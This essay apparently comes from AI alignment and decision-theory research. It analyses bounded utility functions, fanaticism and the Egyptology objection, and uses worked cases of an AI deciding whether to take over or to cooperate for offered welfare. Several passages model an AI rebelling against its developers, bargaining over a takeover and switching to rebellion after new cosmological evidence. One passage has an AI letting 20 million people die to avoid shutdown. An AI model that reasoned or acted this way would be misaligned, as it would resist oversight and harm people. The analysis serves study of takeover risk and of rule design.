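An AI with the normal curve can require much more welfare to cooperate if a successful takeover would remove its uncertainty about all other welfare. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of securing 1,000 units of welfare, and the AI is certain that humans will keep their side of the deal. Its uncertainty about all other welfare is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10,000. If a takeover would leave this uncertainty unchanged, the AI would cooperate for about 499 units. If a successful takeover would remove it, total welfare would be 1,000 for certain, which would put the AI's utility almost at its upper bound. The AI would then require about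 6,745 units to cooperate, more than six times what it could win by rebelling.

Distant populations weaken this motive, because the AI learns nothing about them by taking over the Earth. If their welfare adds a separate uncertainty with a standard deviation of 10,000, the amount the AI would want falls to about 706 units. With a standard deviation of 100,000, it falls to about 502, close to what a risk-neutral AI would want. Large background uncertainty about distant welfare therefore makes the AI willing to gamble for more welfare, but removes most of its interest in controlling the future merely to make it predictable.

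### Rules and other motives

A wide background also makes an AI less willing to break a rule for the sake of welfare. If its utility is again Φ(W) minus 0.01 for breaking the rule, it would have to save roughly this many lives before it did so:

| Standard deviation of the background (lives) | Lives needed to outweigh the rule |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10^9 | 25 million |
| 10^54 | 2.5 × 10^52 |

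With the widest of these backgrounds, the AI would obey the rule even if breaking it were certain to bring about 10^52 good lives.

Tarsney reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about theories that combine welfare with other considerations. He adds the considerations together before applying any attitude to risk. On such a theory, breaking a promise might be as bad as losing 1,000 lives. Only the most extreme views would give an ordinary promise a weight anywhere near 10^9 lives, so the weight of ordinary rules is small compared with the background, and his dominance results still apply.

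The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different utility functions. If the penalty is inside the curve, as in Φ(W − 1,000), the AI will break the rule when doing so is certain to save more than 1,000 lives, no matter how wide the background is. It will also break the rule for almost any decent chance of saving 10^52 lives. If the penalty is outside the curve, as in Φ(W) − 0.01, a wide background deters the AI from breaking the rule. A developer who wants rules to restrain a welfare-maximizing AI should therefore put the penalties for breaking them outside the curve.

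Rules of this kind could work together with offers. In the earlier example, the AI doesn't know whether the universe is crowded or nearly empty, and it has a 50% chance of seizing a future with 10^52 lives. An offer of 10^23 lives was enough only if the AI gave the nearly empty universe a probability above about 0.8%. If the AI also has a rule against taking over, with a weight of 0.01, it cooperates whatever probability it gives to each universe. In the crowded universe, rebellion raises its expected utility by only 0.002, which is less than the rule's weight. In the nearly empty universe, the offer is worth more to the AI than rebellion. The AI would still cooperate if it were only 51% confident that the offer would be honored.

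However, the AI's respect for rules then depends on its beliefs about cosmology. If it learned that the universe was small and empty, it would break the same rule for a much smaller benefit. Developers would also have to give the rule enough weight without making the AI useless in emergencies. If background welfare has a standard deviation of 10^9 lives, a weight of 0.01 stops the AI from breaking a minor regulation to save 20 million people.

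A CARA function over welfare has a different problem when the penalty is applied outside the function. With α = 1 and a normal background with a standard deviation of 100, one extra unit of welfare raises expected utility by about 0.63 × e^5000, so no ordinary penalty would matter. If the background were known to be 100 units, even unlimited extra welfare would add only e^(−100), and a penalty of 0.01 would outweigh it. The background therefore doesn't change the CARA agent's choices between welfare gambles, but it can completely change how large a penalty the agent will accept for more welfare.

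Putting the penalty inside the CARA function makes the agent's choices independent of the background again. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) proves a general version of this for outcomes with several dimensions. Under certain conditions, an agent that ignores independent background risks must evaluate gambles by combining the dimensions into a weighted sum and applying a CARA-like valuation, or by mixing several such valuations. With the penalty inside the function, breaking the rule counts the same as losing a fixed number of lives, which a large enough benefit can outweigh if the AI is confident enough of getting it.

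Wei Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018) describes another way in which concern for total welfare might give way to other motives. Suppose someone is unsure about morality, and total utilitarianism is one of the views they take seriously. Total utilitarianism would have favored trading away influence in a universe like ours for influence in universes with far more resources. Perhaps the person should now act as if that trade had been made, and let their other values decide what to do here. Dai grants that a total utilitarian may not accept this argument, and one reason is that nobody actually made the trade.

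A bounded concern for welfare can yield to an agent's other motives without any imaginary trade, though in different universes from a linear concern. A linear concern has most at stake where resources are greatest, whereas a bounded one has most at stake where the welfare the agent can create is large compared with its uncertainty about everything else. In a universe with enormous resources and an even wider background, an agent would have reason to let a linear concern influence its choices as much as possible, but little reason to put a bounded one ahead of its other motives.

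Those other motives could include the AI's own survival. If it gave survival a weight of 0.01 and the standard deviation were 10^9 lives, it would let 20 million people die rather than allow its developers to shut it down.

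## The objection that remote populations should not matter

Suppose an agent with the S-shaped utility function, which for positive totals is u(W) = W/(1 + W), must choose between one unit of welfare for sure and a 50% chance of three. If it believes the rest of the universe is empty, the sure unit has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.375, so it takes the sure unit. Then it learns that ancient Egypt contained ten units of welfare. The sure unit now has an expected utility of 0.9167 and the gamble 0.9188, so the agent gambles, even though nothing it can affect has changed.

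Any utility function with both a floor and a ceiling leads to reversals like this in some cases. A CARA agent avoids them because a known background never changes how it ranks its options. Some philosophers think these reversals are absurd enough to count against bounding utility at all.

### From the average view to bounded utility

The objection was first raised against the average view, on which an outcome is better if the average welfare of everyone who ever lives is higher. According to *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022), Jefferson McMahan made it first, in 1981, though philosophers often credit Derek Parfit. Suppose ten people are alive, each with a welfare of 5, and a couple could have a child with a welfare of 6. If no one else had ever lived, the child would raise the average. But if ten ancient Egyptians each had a welfare of 9, the average is already 7 and the child would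 lower it. The average view therefore implies that the couple should find out how well ancient Egyptians lived before deciding whether to have the child.

The total view has no such problem, because adding the same amount to two totals can't change which is larger. An agent with bounded utility over total welfare also avoids it when the agent knows what each option will lead to. The problem arises only when an option is risky, but handling risky options is the reason for bounding utility.

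Wilkinson uses the objection against everyone who rejects fanaticism. He defines fanaticism as the view that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is a finite value V such that a chance ε of V, with a value of 0 otherwise, is better than v for sure. The 0 can represent any starting point, including a universe already full of happy lives.

In Wilkinson's example, a donor can spend $2,000 either to prevent one death from malaria for certain or to fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of letting blissful lives continue forever. Under expected value theory, the research is the better choice even if that chance is one in 10^100. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, treats such cases as obvious counterexamples to the theory. Wilkinson replies that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. He cites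 a finding that jurors convict as readily on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as they do when the chance is one in a million.

Applied to utility with a floor and a ceiling, the Egyptology objection has two premises:

1. If neither of two options changes some past event, that event makes no difference to which option is better.
2. If utility is a function of total welfare with a floor and a ceiling, past events that neither option changes sometimes do make a difference.
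3. Therefore, utility should not be a function of this kind.

The second premise is true, as the opening example shows. The first premise implies background independence, the principle that adding the same unaffected welfare to every option should not change how the options rank.

A defender of bounded utility might compare the bounded agent to people who take more risks as they get richer, which often happens and which nobody thinks is absurd. The cases differ because losing $1,000 harms a rich person less than a poor one, whereas saving a life does as much good whether or not the Egyptians were happy. The bounded agent can say only that it cares about total welfare, which includes the welfare of the Egyptians.

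That answer is coherent, but it weakens the case for adding up welfare at all. Many arguments for the total view start from the idea that unaffected people should not influence a comparison. A comment on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self undermining* accepts that a bounded utility function can be rational, but argues that someone who gives up principles like this one has little reason left to be a utilitarian.

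### The Indology objection

An agent can keep background independence and still reject fanaticism, as a CARA agent does for good outcomes. Wilkinson thinks this combination has an even stranger consequence. He sets his example in the Indus Valley, which had a Bronze Age civilization that archaeologists know less about than they do about ancient Egypt.

Suppose an agent thinks a one-in-a-thousand chance of a prize is never better than one unit for sure, however large the prize. If the agent is uncertain how much welfare the Indus Valley contained, and its uncertainty follows a Laplace or Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least 1,000, the long shot stochastically dominates the sure unit for a large enough prize. (This follows from Tarsney's theorems.) The argument then runs:

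1. If fanaticism is false, some long shot is no better than some sure gain, however large the prize.
2. By background independence, the long shot is still no better if the agent knows how much welfare the Indus Valley contained, whatever the amount.
3. By stochastic dominance, the long shot is better if the agent is uncertain enough about that amount.
4. The agent must therefore consider the long shot better now, while knowing that it would stop thinking so whatever it learned.
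5. Rationality cannot require this, so fanaticism is true.

The agent can already predict what it would conclude after years of excavating the Indus Valley, but it may not adopt that conclusion until it has done the digging.

This objection does not apply to an agent that maximizes the expectation of a utility function with a floor and a ceiling. Such an agent compares two options by averaging the difference in their expected utility over the possible background levels. If the average favours the gamble, the gamble must be better at some of those levels. So an agent that chooses the gamble while uncertain could learn a background level at which it would still choose the gamble.

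The agent with the normal curve gambles in the one-or-three choice when the background has a standard deviation of 100. If it learned the exact background, it would take the sure unit if the level were above about −0.7 and gamble if it were below. It can't predict which it would do after the research, because the background is about equally likely to be above or below that level.

The objection does apply to Tarsney's view that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options. If the level of the background is known, then whatever it is, neither option dominates, so the gamble is not better. But the gamble is better when uncertainty about the background is wide enough. A cautious CARA agent has the same problem if the background has heavy tails and the agent agrees to respect dominance.

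### Methuselah's box

Tarsney accepts that it seems counterintuitive for choices to depend on uncertainty about distant beings, and he tries to make this dependence intelligible with a story. Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist. He has one choice to make, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500 years, with nothing otherwise. Tarsney thinks either option is permissible.

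Suppose there is also a box that, after Methuselah chooses, will produce a random number from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero with a scale of 10,000. He will receive that many extra years of happy life, or of unhappy life if the number is negative. Happy and unhappy years from the box and his choice offset each other, leaving him with a single total.

The best reason for taking the 100 years was that they were guaranteed. With the box, nothing is guaranteed, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any total:

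| Total happy years | Chance with the safe option | Chance with the gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 100 | 50.00% | 50.16% |
| At least 1,500 | 45.57% | 45.73% |

The differences are small but favour the gamble at every level. Tarsney concludes that Methuselah should gamble, even though his choice does not affect the box.

Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who faces the same options and has the same uncertainty about welfare in the rest of the universe. Alice gives a year of happy life the same weight whoever lives it, so distant populations matter to her exactly as the box matters to Methuselah. Someone could object that the box changes Methuselah's own life, whereas distant strangers don't affect Alice's. But this is an objection to caring about total welfare, so an agent that does care about total welfare can't make it.

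I find this a convincing reply to the charge that uncertainty about unaffected welfare is irrelevant, but it doesn't answer the Indology objection. If Methuselah knew that he would take the 100 years whatever number he saw on opening the box, it would still be odd for him to have to gamble while the box was closed.

The story also does not justify the reversal in the case of Egypt's ten units, where the agent knows the background exactly. If Methuselah knew that the box would give him ten years, the safe option would again guarantee a minimum, and neither option would dominate.

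### Principles that cannot all be true

Objections of this kind assume that we can ignore what we don't affect. The most general version of that assumption, which Russell (2023) calls Separability in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, is that for any uncertain prospects X, Y and B, X is better than Y exactly when X with B added is better than Y with B added. Russell proves that if only the number of happy lives matters, Separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance.

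The proof uses three lotteries. Lottery W is the St. Petersburg game, with a prize of 2^n happy lives if the coin first lands heads on toss n. The other two lotteries also depend on a separate bonus coin:

| Bonus coin | W | X | Y | X + Y | W + W |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 2^n | 1 | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 2^(n+1) | 2^(n+1) |
| Tails | 2^n | 2^(n+1) − 1 | 1 | 2^(n+1) | 2^(n+1) |

X has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W has the same probabilities of two, four, eight, and so on, so W dominates X. It dominates Y for the same reason. By Separability, having W both here and in a distant galaxy is better than having X here and W there, which is better than having X here and Y there. But the last two columns of the table, X + Y and W + W, are identical, so W + W would have to be better than itself.

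*A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (Goodsell 2020) illustrates a related result with a story. God tosses a coin until it lands tails, then presses either a red button or a blue one at random. You must connect one of the buttons to a device that creates 2^n people on Jupiter, where n is the number of tosses. A representative of Saturn connects the blue button to a device that creates 2^n people on Saturn.

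If you choose red, exactly one planet gets its people, so there is a 1/2 chance of two people in all, a 1/4 chance of four, and so on. If you choose blue, there is a 1/2 chance of nobody, a 1/4 chance of four people, a 1/8 chance of eight, and so on. If their lives are good, red dominates blue. You therefore need to know what the representative of Saturn did, even though the two planets never interact. Goodsell adds that we could replace Saturn with the Egypt of Ramesses II and concludes that the original Egyptology objection is indecisive.

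Both examples are a problem for anyone who thinks remote events can never matter, including a risk-neutral utilitarian. But they only partly excuse the bounded agent, because they need prizes that grow without limit and a remote lottery that shares its coin tosses with the local one. The bounded agent's choice can change without either of these, over ten units of known welfare.

The last step of the Indology objection relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if, for every possible answer to some question, X is not better than Y given that answer, then X is not better than Y now. Russell proves separately that "Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that Fanaticism is false."

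If fanaticism is true, we can choose prizes that grow so fast that a 1/2^n chance of the nth prize is always better than getting the previous prize for certain. A lottery that gives each prize with that probability is better than any prize it could give. If we run two such lotteries independently and make every prize in the second slightly larger, the second lottery dominates the first, so it should be better. But no prize from the second lottery is better than the first lottery, so Negative Reflection implies that the second lottery is not better, which contradicts dominance.

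The Indology objection uses both principles to argue for fanaticism, and together they rule it out. Its premises therefore can't all be true.

Negative Reflection also has trouble with outcomes that are hard to compare. Suppose neither a wilderness hike nor a wonderful play is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to either doesn't change this. One ticket gives you the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the play if it lands tails. Another gives you the play on heads and the hike on tails. The first ticket dominates the second, since both give an even chance of the hike and the play, and the first might add a sticker. But the first isn't better given either result of the toss, so Negative Reflection implies that it isn't better overall.

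### Two ways to bound utility

Russell considers two ways to reject fanaticism while keeping stochastic dominance and Negative Reflection. The first, which is the approach discussed so far, applies a bounded function to the sum of near and far welfare and gives up background independence. The second applies a bounded function to near and far welfare separately and adds the results. An agent with this second kind of utility function ignores distant welfare when making local choices, even under uncertainty, and its utility is bounded above and below.

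The drawback of the second approach is that the agent no longer cares only about total welfare. If it applies the S-shaped function to each part, ten units nearby and ten far away have a combined utility of 1.82, while twenty units in one place have a utility of 0.95. If both parts already have ten units, no amount of additional happiness far away could make up for losing the ten nearby.

Separate curves could also make an AI much harder to satisfy. Its utility can't exceed 2 with two regions, but the limit rises to a billion if there are a billion galaxies, each with its own curve. Once such an AI had filled one galaxy with happy beings, it would gain little by adding more there, but it could gain as much from filling the next galaxy as it did from the first, so it would still want to fill them all, even though it would be cautious within each one.

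Russell also proves that background independence, together with a weak version of the sure-thing principle and a few other assumptions, implies fanaticism about good outcomes, bad outcomes or both. The CARA function, for example, is fanatical only about bad outcomes. Russell doesn't claim to know which principle is false, and says that all the consistent views are very strange.

### Wilkinson's answer

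Wilkinson, in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, accepts that Separability is false and replaces it with a weaker principle, that we may ignore the background only when it is probabilistically independent of the options. This blocks Russell's proof, where the near and far lotteries depend on the same coin flip. Most of our choices meet the condition, because what we do today is usually uncorrelated with what happened in ancient Egypt.

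Russell had instead considered restricting the principle to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. Wilkinson objects that our choices could then still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a lottery with infinitely many possible prizes. He also thinks we should usually treat distant events as having infinitely many possible values, so the restricted principle would rarely apply.

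The weaker principle needs a justification that does not also support the inconsistent one. Wilkinson rejects two candidates before proposing the "Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle". It applies when you are choosing between X and Y without knowing the answer to some question, and each possible answer would change the options only by adding a fixed amount to both. If X is at least as good as Y given every possible answer, then X is at least as good overall.

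A bounded agent can accept this principle, because the agent averages over the possible answers. But Wilkinson's argument also needs the claim that adding a fixed amount leaves the ranking unchanged, which a bounded agent denies. Wilkinson supports this claim by suggesting that differences in value are more fundamental than levels of value, and admits that some people will disagree. So the disagreement is still about background independence, which the new principle gives a bounded agent no independent reason to accept.

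Even the weaker principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies nearly everything that expected value theory does. If some wide background makes the gamble dominate the sure unit, the gamble must also be better in an otherwise empty universe. An agent could then never choose one sure unit over a 50% chance of three. Wilkinson grants that the principle leaves almost no room for ordinary risk aversion. Someone who finds such risk aversion reasonable could instead reject the principle and conclude that the background does matter.

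### The cost of each alternative

Beckstead and Thomas also count strange dependence on remote places among the drawbacks of timidity, but they argue that every alternative has serious drawbacks too. In their main example, God gives you a ticket on your deathbed for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives you 100 years with probability 0.999^2, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and reduces its probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and you will almost certainly die at once.

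Anyone offered these trades must refuse one, end up with the hopeless ticket, or deny that a series of improvements leads to something better. An agent with the S-shaped function accepts three trades and refuses the fourth, because the fourth would lower its expected utility from 0.9960 (1,000 years with probability 0.997) to 0.9959 (10,000 years with probability 0.996). But if its total already included a million years of happy life in the distant past, it would accept nine trades. The shape of the utility function causes both the agent's timidity and its dependence on the past.

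Another example shows how severe the timidity can be. Suppose 10^10 extra years of happy life would bring your utility very close to its upper bound. If a coin lands heads, option A gives you those years and option B gives you 10^80. If it lands tails, A gives you one hour of misery and B gives you two. A bounded agent would choose A, giving up an even chance of vastly more happiness to avoid an even chance of one extra hour of misery.

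Bounded utility can even lead an agent to bet on very unlikely outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. Suppose that past welfare was a million units if the records are genuine and zero if they are fake. An agent with the S-shaped function can add either 1,000 units only if the records are genuine, or one unit only if they are fake. The agent chooses the single unit if it thinks the probability of a conspiracy is above about two in a billion. For the same reason, the possibility of a nearly empty universe had so much influence on an AI considering a takeover.

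Reckless theories have their own problems. They imply that some lotteries are better than every one of their possible prizes. They also lead to what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession, where any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any finite payoff for certain. Evidence against the infinite payoff would make no difference unless it reduced the probability to zero.

I don't think this comparison favours unbounded utility. Letting a decision depend on ancient Egypt looks irrational, but so does giving up a billion lives for a chance of one in 10^100. How serious the Egyptology objection is therefore depends partly on how often remote facts would change a real decision.

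### When the unaffected population is large

The objection was first raised against the average view, and a result about that view gives some reason to expect the effect to be less erratic than it sounds. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that when the unaffected population is large enough, the average view ranks outcomes in almost the same way as an additive theory.

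Suppose the unaffected population has Z people with an average welfare of c, and an option leads to a further N people with a total welfare of T. The overall average exceeds c by

(T − cN)/(N + Z)

When Z is much larger than N, the denominator is nearly the same for every option. The average view then ranks options by T − cN, which adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below c. Philosophers call this way of ranking options critical-level utilitarianism.

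Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which 10 billion people have a welfare of 1. We can either raise their welfare to 2 or create more people with a welfare of 1.5. The table shows the resulting averages if the second option creates 100 billion people:

| Unaffected population | Average if we improve existing lives | Average if we create new people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 1 trillion people, average welfare 0 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
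| 1 trillion people, average welfare 2 | 2.00 | 1.95 |

With no unaffected population, the average view ranks improving existing lives above creating new people. With a trillion unaffected people at welfare zero, it ranks creating new people higher, as the total view does. But if the trillion have an average welfare of 2, it again ranks improving existing lives higher. A large remote population makes the average view behave like an additive theory, but that population's average welfare determines which additive theory it resembles.

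Tarsney and Thomas argue that the unaffected population is at least several orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population. Average utilitarians therefore have more reason to care about humanity's survival than their theory seems to imply.

A large known background similarly makes the S-shaped agent almost risk-neutral about small stakes, though it makes an agent with the normal curve more cautious.

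### How much one discovery would change

Suppose an AI has the normal curve, and its background uncertainty is normal and centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10^9 lives. Suppose also that ancient Egypt contributes an independent part of this uncertainty, with a standard deviation of 10 million lives. Because variances add, learning everything about Egypt would reduce the overall standard deviation by only about 0.005%. Even if the AI learned that Egypt was 10 million lives better than expected, the gamble would still be worth 1.5 times as much as the sure unit, to ten decimal places.

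A discovery that did not reduce this AI's uncertainty would have to raise the expected background by about 4.8 × 10^17 lives, or nearly half a billion standard deviations, to make the AI take the sure unit. Egyptology is therefore irrelevant to the AI's ordinary decisions.

But uncertainty about the background still makes the AI gamble, when it would take the sure unit if it knew that the background was zero. Wilkinson considers this kind of dependence less damaging than dependence on actual events, partly because an agent may know enough about ancient Egypt to limit its uncertainty. That doesn't help much when the background is the whole universe.

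The AI's ordinary choices are almost the same as those of someone who ignored remote populations and maximized expected welfare, so critics who think those populations should make no difference have little to object to in these choices. They can still object that the AI chooses for the wrong reason and would choose differently if it knew more.

### When the news is about the whole universe

Discoveries about the size of the background as a whole would affect the AI far more than Egyptology could. Suppose the AI with a 50% chance of seizing a future with 10^52 lives is unsure whether the universe is nearly empty, so that the background has a standard deviation of 4 × 10^21 lives, or crowded, so that the standard deviation is 10^54. If it gives the nearly empty universe a probability of 5%, it will cooperate in return for about 3 × 10^21 lives.

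Then astronomers find possible signs of life in the atmosphere of a distant planet. Suppose this evidence is 20 times as likely in the crowded universe as in the nearly empty one. The probability of the nearly empty universe falls from 5% to about 0.26%, and the smallest offer the AI will accept rises to about 3 × 10^51 lives, a third of the prize. The AI's values, its chance of success and its trust in humans have not changed. A test before the announcement would have shown that the AI was very easy to satisfy.

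The change can be this sudden because the AI's caution came almost entirely from the small chance that the universe was nearly empty. An AI that had given a nearly empty universe a 50% probability would hardly react to the same discovery, because the probability would fall only to about 5%. Evidence for an empty universe would instead make the AI easier to satisfy.

The AI is still rational, because it responds to evidence as an expected utility maximizer should. But developers would have to predict its beliefs about cosmology as well as its values. They might also be tempted to hide or falsify astronomical evidence, and an AI that suspected this would discount what they told it.

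A rule against taking over would prevent the switch in this example, even if breaking it reduced the AI's utility by only 0.01.

The AI would also have a reason to investigate the universe. Suppose humans offer it 10^23 lives while it still gives the nearly empty universe a probability of 5%, and it has no rule against taking over. Cooperating then raises its expected utility by 0.025. If it could learn which universe it was in before deciding, without losing any utility in the process, it would cooperate in the nearly empty one and rebel in the crowded one, which would increase the expected gain to about 0.027. It should therefore accept such astronomical information, which has a 95% chance of leading it to rebel.
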